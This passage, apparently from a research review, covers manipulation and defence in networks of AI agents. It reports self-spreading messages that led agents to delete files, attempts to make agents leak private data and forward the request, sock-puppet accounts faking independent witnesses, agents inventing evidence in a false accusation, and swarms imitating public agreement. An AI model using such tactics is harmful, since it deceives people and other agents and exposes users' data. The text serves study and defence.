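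The full version succeeded partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements covered everything they could respond to. Baumann and Starnini tested one small model with one prompt and four posts, and even that took about two million queries per post. Measuring each of ten personas separately would take ten times as many queries, and giving the agents memory would add far more situations to measure.

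A test with two options also misses attacks that first move the group to a third option. And a table of word choices leaves out anything the tester didn't think of, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on another company.

Live trials are better at finding unexpected behaviour. Shapira et al. (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, persistent files and unrestricted command-line access. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used or attacked the agents and found ten vulnerabilities and six protective behaviours. Such a trial can show that a failure is possible, but one run with six agents gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

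### A short warning in the prompt

The clearest measurement of a defence comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread because each agent that adopts them passes them on. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The program then wiped the conversation but kept each agent's files, and paired the agents that had stored the idea with new ones. The researchers used a language model to write and improve the messages, and found four that spread through long chains of agents. One was a harmless advertisement, and another led agents to delete files.

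If an agent stored the idea in a file that the program added to every prompt, it passed the idea on in 55 per cent of attempts. If it stored the idea in another file, the rate was 17 per cent, mostly because the agent ignored it or never noticed it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the new agents' standing instructions. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. None of the four ideas spread any further. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the sender to remove the idea from its own files.

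The researchers tested the defence against messages designed to beat it by running their improvement process for 15 generations against warned copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the messages could read the failed conversations. None of the more than 150 attempts got past the first new agent, and most did not convince even that one.

This is strong evidence for one model and one kind of threat. All the successful ideas contained an explicit request to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. A committed agent in the letter game makes no such request and just keeps playing its letter, so there is little reason to expect the warning to raise a convention's critical mass. The warning could also block useful messages, since an agent that follows it literally would refuse a genuine security notice that asks it to change a password and alert its neighbours.

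### Protective habits in a live network

Microsoft Research observed an unplanned defence in tests of an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running several OpenAI models, acted for different people. The agents had interacted with one another for weeks, and could post in a forum, send messages, trade and vote on posts. In one test, a single message reached all six agents in the test group. It asked each recipient to disclose private data and forward the request.

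A few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages without being instructed to. One wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

Microsoft Research calls these early signs and does not report how much the refusal rate changed. The agents that refused may also have learned from the forum's discussion of the earlier attacks. In a controlled test, researchers would hide the statement from half of the newcomers and compare how often each half refuses.

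Falsehoods spread on the forum by the same means. After the researchers induced one agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour, 42 agents posted 299 comments, some with invented evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. Therefore, if a few agents can establish a good habit in a network, a few can also start a false accusation there.

### Design choices

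Researchers have suggested several other ways to make groups harder to manipulate. The evidence for most of these proposals comes from experiments that measured a weakness but did not test the remedy.

| Design choice | Closest evidence | Tested as a protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing different models | Mixed groups in naming games | No |
| Protecting hubs | Committed agents placed on hubs | No |
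| Longer memory | Simulated agents that count words | Only in simple simulations |
| Verified identity | One attacker posing as three agents | No |
| Monitoring group behaviour | Models of how groups tip | No |

Mixing models could help protect a group because different models have different weaknesses. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every spreading idea, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose each carrier of an idea meets four agents and converts half of those that are not immune. If no agents are immune, each carrier creates two new ones on average. If more than half are immune, it creates fewer than one, and the idea dies out. If each carrier meets ten agents, more than 80 per cent would have to be immune. For conventions, mixing has drawbacks, since some mixed groups never agreed and others tended to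 adopt the strongest model's label.

Protecting hubs makes sense because attackers need far fewer agents at hubs than elsewhere. Baumann and Starnini would also audit hubs first, since errors in measuring hubs' responses distort the forecast most. But *Network topology* varied only the attackers' positions, and the benefit of keeping attackers off the hubs depends on how well connected the next-best positions are. If an operator fixes the hubs' choices instead, it will also be harder for the group to leave a bad convention.

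A longer memory raised the critical mass in the simulations by Centola and colleagues. *Network topology* could not test this effect in language models because it kept its agents' memory at five interactions. Longer memory may also have drawbacks. In other experiments, it left clustered groups divided among more letters and increased the strongest model's advantage. Lasting files that agents could edit also carried ideas from one conversation to the next in the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

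Verified identity would address a trick that worked on many agents in Microsoft's network. Three accounts under one attacker's control made the same false claim, and each named the other two as witnesses. An agent that checked with them believed it had independent confirmation. Proof that the accounts had one owner would have exposed the trick. Verified identity would not help against an agent with a genuine identity whose owner has told it never to compromise.

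Monitoring is difficult because a convention can stay popular until just before it collapses, as in the two-word naming game. A monitor could look for slower recovery from small disturbances, which occurs as the population approaches the threshold for collapse. In a group of two dozen agents, however, chance fluctuations might hide this slowing.

### Swarms that imitate public agreement

Committed agents can also join groups of people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about swarms of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of them. By posting in many separate communities, a swarm could make it look as though people on all sides had independently reached the same view. People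 tend to adjust their opinions to those of their peers, so the apparent agreement could become real.

Part of this is well supported. Microsoft's test shows that agents can mistake a few accounts controlled by one attacker for independent witnesses. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for ideas that agents had spread to one another on Moltbook and found mostly coordinated posting. In the most prominent case, seven accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity died down soon after they stopped. An operator who can flood a site with posts can make an idea prominent even if other agents don't spread it.

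It is less certain that a swarm would change what people believe. In a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this study but argue that human operators limited the campaign's speed and scale, and that it also aimed to spread distrust.

For tipping points, Schroeder and colleagues rely on the face-naming experiment and the letter game, where nobody had a reason to care which option won. People do have reasons to care about political opinions, and in the experiment by Ehret and colleagues, partisan images on the options were enough to undermine a change that new payoffs favoured. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could work from the edges of a social network. In the word game, a minority had to be largest when it held poorly connected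 positions, although cheap accounts would make a large minority easier to assemble.

The warning in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) is conditional, and co-author Jonas Kunst says the group is "not predicting outcomes". A swarm could do harm without persuading anyone. Another co-author, Kevin Leyton-Brown, expects people to trust unfamiliar voices less, which could help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to get through.

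Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms watch for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. They also suggest stronger proof of identity, labels on posts that probably come from a swarm, and an end to advertising revenue from such posts. They do not measure how well these proposals would work, and they acknowledge that attackers could train swarms to resemble real grassroots movements. Identity checks could also exclude people without documents and endanger dissidents who need anonymity.

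One proposal is to test detectors on simulated swarms in artificial social networks. The results would depend on how realistic the simulated users are. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cautions against substituting language models for human populations without separate validation.

### Planting a good convention

A committed minority could also spread a useful habit, as the privacy statement on Microsoft's platform may have done by accident. An operator could do this deliberately by planting agents that, for example, always check with their owners before sharing private data. A company that controls every agent can write the rule into their prompts, so planted agents would be useful mainly on networks where the agents belong to many owners. A small number might be enough if the new habit clearly benefits those who share it, since a higher reward for the new word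 lowered the threshold in Centola and colleagues' simulations.

It is unclear who should decide what counts as a good convention. The operator would be changing how other people's agents behave without asking their owners, who might disagree with the convention and never learn that someone had chosen it. The change could also persist after the planted agents were gone.

Schroeder and colleagues see the same problem with defensive agents that would answer a swarm's messages on social media, because a government could use them to suppress dissent or favour incumbents. They would therefore allow these agents only under independent oversight, with public criteria for what counts as manipulation and a clear label on every message. They also doubt that well-meaning swarms could simply cancel out malicious ones, because outrage often spreads better than civil argument and honest operators cannot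 use deception.

Labeling the members of a planted minority might make it less effective. In both the face-naming experiment and the letter game, ordinary members could not tell who was committed, so those results do not show how large an openly declared minority would have to be to change a convention. If owners would accept only declared agents, deliberate steering would depend on that critical mass.

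The knowledge needed to protect a group can also help someone manipulate it. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* notes that forecasts of opinion change could help a platform dampen a runaway consensus, or help someone else steer a population towards a chosen view. Similarly, an operator could use a measured critical mass to judge how secure a convention is, and an attacker could use it to decide how many agents to deploy.
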